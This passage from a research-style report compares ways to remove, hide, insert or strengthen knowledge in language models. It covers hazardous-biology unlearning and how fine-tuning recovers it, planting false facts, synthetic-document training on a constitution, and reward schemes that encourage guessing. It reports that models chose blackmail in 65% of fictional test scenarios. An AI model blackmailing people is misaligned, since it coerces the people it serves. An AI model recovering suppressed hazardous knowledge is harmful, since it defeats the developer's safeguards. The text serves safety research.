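Jin and colleagues tried to get the same benefit from models that had already finished pretraining. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Their method, REX, copies the eight experts in each layer that are used most for hazardous text compared with general text. Training on hazardous text then changes only the copies and the router, while training on general text leaves the copies out. The developer then deletes the copies and applies a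 light version of RMU to the remaining model.

The table gives accuracy on the WMDP biology questions for Qwen3.5, in per cent, before and after the same fine-tuning on ordinary instructions.

| Version | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 | 84.0 |
| RMU alone, with the settings REX uses | 41.6 | 78.8 |
| REX, fine-tuned without the copied experts | 32.4 | 63.0 |
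| REX, fine-tuned with the copied experts, which are then deleted | 32.4 | 42.8 |

Jin and colleagues emphasise the last row, where little of the knowledge returned. That result is useful to a developer who wants to keep training a model before releasing it. People who download the released model don't have the copied experts, so the third row is closer to their situation. In that row, about 60% of the lost accuracy came back even though the training text left out the life sciences, whereas someone trying to recover the knowledge would train on biology.

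Deleting the copied experts without applying RMU lowered accuracy only to 62.9%. Putting them back into the finished model raised accuracy from 32.4% to 80.8%. The copied experts and the rest of the network therefore each held enough knowledge to answer most of the questions. This fits the earlier evidence that models store facts more than once, and means REX still relies on suppression for much of its effect.

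### Can robust deletion be cheap?

Some researchers think that robust deletion in ordinary models will always take a lot of compute. They argue that a network doesn't store each topic separately, since the same weights support many kinds of prediction. Removing a topic would then mean rebuilding much of that shared structure, which would take more compute the more has to change. The oracle-matching experiment supports this view, and so does the large amount of compute UNDO needs to damage and repair a model.

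More optimistic researchers blame imprecise methods. A method can make "Paris" less likely after "The capital of France is" in many ways, such as weakening what the model has learned about the word "capital". This damages other facts, and later training on any capital can reverse the weakening. A more selective method would change only what is specific to France. Xiao and colleagues' success in avoiding the directions that many facts share supports this view.

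The pessimists have the stronger case for broad subjects such as virology, where no method that uses little computing power has come close to matching filtering. The question is more open for a small set of separate facts. Xiao and colleagues may have removed such facts one by one, or may only have hidden them. The two sides may also mean different things by "robust". No method here, including filtering, would stop someone with good data and enough computing power from teaching the model the subject. A method that uses little computing power could still be worthwhile if it made recovering the knowledge harder than learning the subject from other sources.

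### Deleting by teaching false facts

Insertion can also have the effect of deletion. The developer leaves a true fact in the model but adds several false alternatives, training the model until it gives them all the same probability as the truth and its user can't tell which is true. Suppose a dangerous procedure has ten steps and the model gives equal probability to four versions of each step. The steps then combine into 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible procedures, only one of which is entirely right.

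The protection is much weaker if an attacker can check each step separately, because 30 checks would then be enough. It also fails if the falsehoods follow a pattern. If the developer had raised every temperature by 20 degrees, anyone who noticed could lower them all again. Deeb and Roger's definition of removal requires that the final weights not depend on which version is true.

Attempts so far to block knowledge by inserting false information have failed. Deeb and Roger trained models on wrong answers, but retraining recovered most of the facts the models had learned in pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues tried a larger version on their filtered models. They had a language model rewrite the hazardous-biology documents with errors, subtle in one version and radical in another, and mixed the results into the last stage of pretraining. This seemed to slow relearning slightly, but it gave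 no convincing improvement over filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on hazardous biology.

The higher scores may come from flaws in the test. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% on the WMDP biology questions, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that text about biology, even when false, helped the models use clues of this kind. They also rewrote each document separately, so the errors may not have been consistent with each other. Slocum and colleagues had more success inserting false facts by writing every document from one detailed description. But their adversarial probe could still separate most of the false facts from true ones, so someone with the weights and a few known answers might be able to tell which other facts are false.

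Inserting false knowledge would raise ethical problems even if it worked. A student or safety officer might ask an innocent question and get a planted error, which could cause an accident in a laboratory. If the developer published a list of the errors to protect such people, attackers could use it too. Filtering and refusal avoid this problem because a model can decline to answer or say that it doesn't know.

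Planting false beliefs in models would also give them less reason to trust the developer, who may want to make them promises, such as a reward for cooperating. This trust matters most if models have interests of their own, but it could also matter if developers just want models to believe what they are told. So far, planting falsehoods hasn't worked better than filtering, which weakens the case for it.

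### Giving a model a belief

Developers can insert true or useful beliefs with the same tools, and by 2026 at least one laboratory was doing so in its production models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic trains its Claude models on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out the character and values the company wants Claude to have. Anthropic also trains them on fictional stories in which AI systems behave well.

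In one experiment, training on a large set of such documents and stories cut the rate at which a model chose blackmail in fictional test scenarios from 65% to 19%. Improvements from training on documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. This is some of the best evidence that knowledge from synthetic documents can survive further training, but the evidence is about a model's general character and may not hold for a single fact.

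Models trained on the same documents rewritten as conversations remembered the constitution's contents less well. The researchers suggest this is because models normally learn facts from documents, whereas a conversation containing unfamiliar claims might teach the assistant to make things up.

Kutasov and colleagues warn that a model could learn to recite the constitution without acting on it. A developer should therefore test a belief in situations that don't resemble the training data. They found that training a model on scenarios close to their tests improved its results on those tests, but helped much less elsewhere. Training on 3 million tokens of Claude advising users about their own ethical dilemmas produced test results as good as training on 85 million tokens of the test-like scenarios, and the resulting model also behaved better in a broader assessment.

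Before relying on an inserted belief, a developer should check three things:

- Later training. Run every remaining stage of training first and then test the belief, because edits can fade during unrelated fine-tuning.
- Challenge. Use several of the robustness tests for belief depth, because a model can hold to a belief in one setting and drop it in another.
- Use in reasoning. Set tasks that depend on the belief but don't mention it, including tasks that combine it with other facts.

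The required pass rate depends on how the developer will use the model. If a model acts on a belief 95% of the time, and its decisions are independent, the chance that it fails to do so at least once in 20 decisions is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A belief that looks firm in a test of single answers may therefore be too unreliable for a long task.

Slocum and colleagues found that synthetic documents worked better in larger models, and still worked when a model had information about the technique. They caution that their experiments covered isolated facts, while many safety uses would require a whole system of connected beliefs, or values.

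### Making recall more reliable

Strengthening true knowledge seems the safest of the three aims, since reinforcement learning can improve recall without teaching the model anything false. But it can encourage guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, a model with even a 2% chance of being right does better on average by guessing. If a wrong answer costs c points, guessing pays only when the probability p of being right satisfies

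p − c(1 − p) > 0, or p > c / (1 + c)

With c = 3, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. For medical or safety information, a developer should therefore count wrong answers separately from admissions of ignorance, since an increase in total accuracy could hide an increase in confident errors.

Questions about invented people or places would show whether the model has learned to guess, because the right response is always to say it doesn't know. The developer should also test the strengthened facts after later training and in problems that combine them.

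Strengthening could also bring back suppressed facts, so a developer who has suppressed hazardous knowledge should test for it again after any training meant to improve recall.

For each aim, the table lists an operation, the main test it needs, and a failure that researchers have already seen. The failure listed for recall is instead one that the scoring rule makes likely.

| Aim | Operation | Test to run | Known failure |
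|---|---|---|---|
| Keep hazardous knowledge from users of an interface | Suppression, with filters on prompts and answers | Systematic attempts to get around it, on the finished model | Ordinary fine-tuning brings the knowledge back |
| Keep hazardous knowledge out of published weights | None after training: filter the data, or confine the topic to removable weights | Long retraining on the topic, with and without relevant passages in the prompt | A filtered model can use dangerous information in its prompt |
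| Hide true facts among false ones | Inserting false alternatives | Relearning tests, and probes that try to sort true from false | No clear gain over filtering, and higher scores on some hazardous-knowledge tests |
| Give a model a belief | Inserting with varied synthetic documents | Later training, challenge, and tasks that depend on the belief without mentioning it | Implausible beliefs collapse when challenged |
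| Recall true information reliably | Strengthening with reinforcement learning | New questions, invented subjects, and later training | Scoring that doesn't penalise errors rewards guessing |
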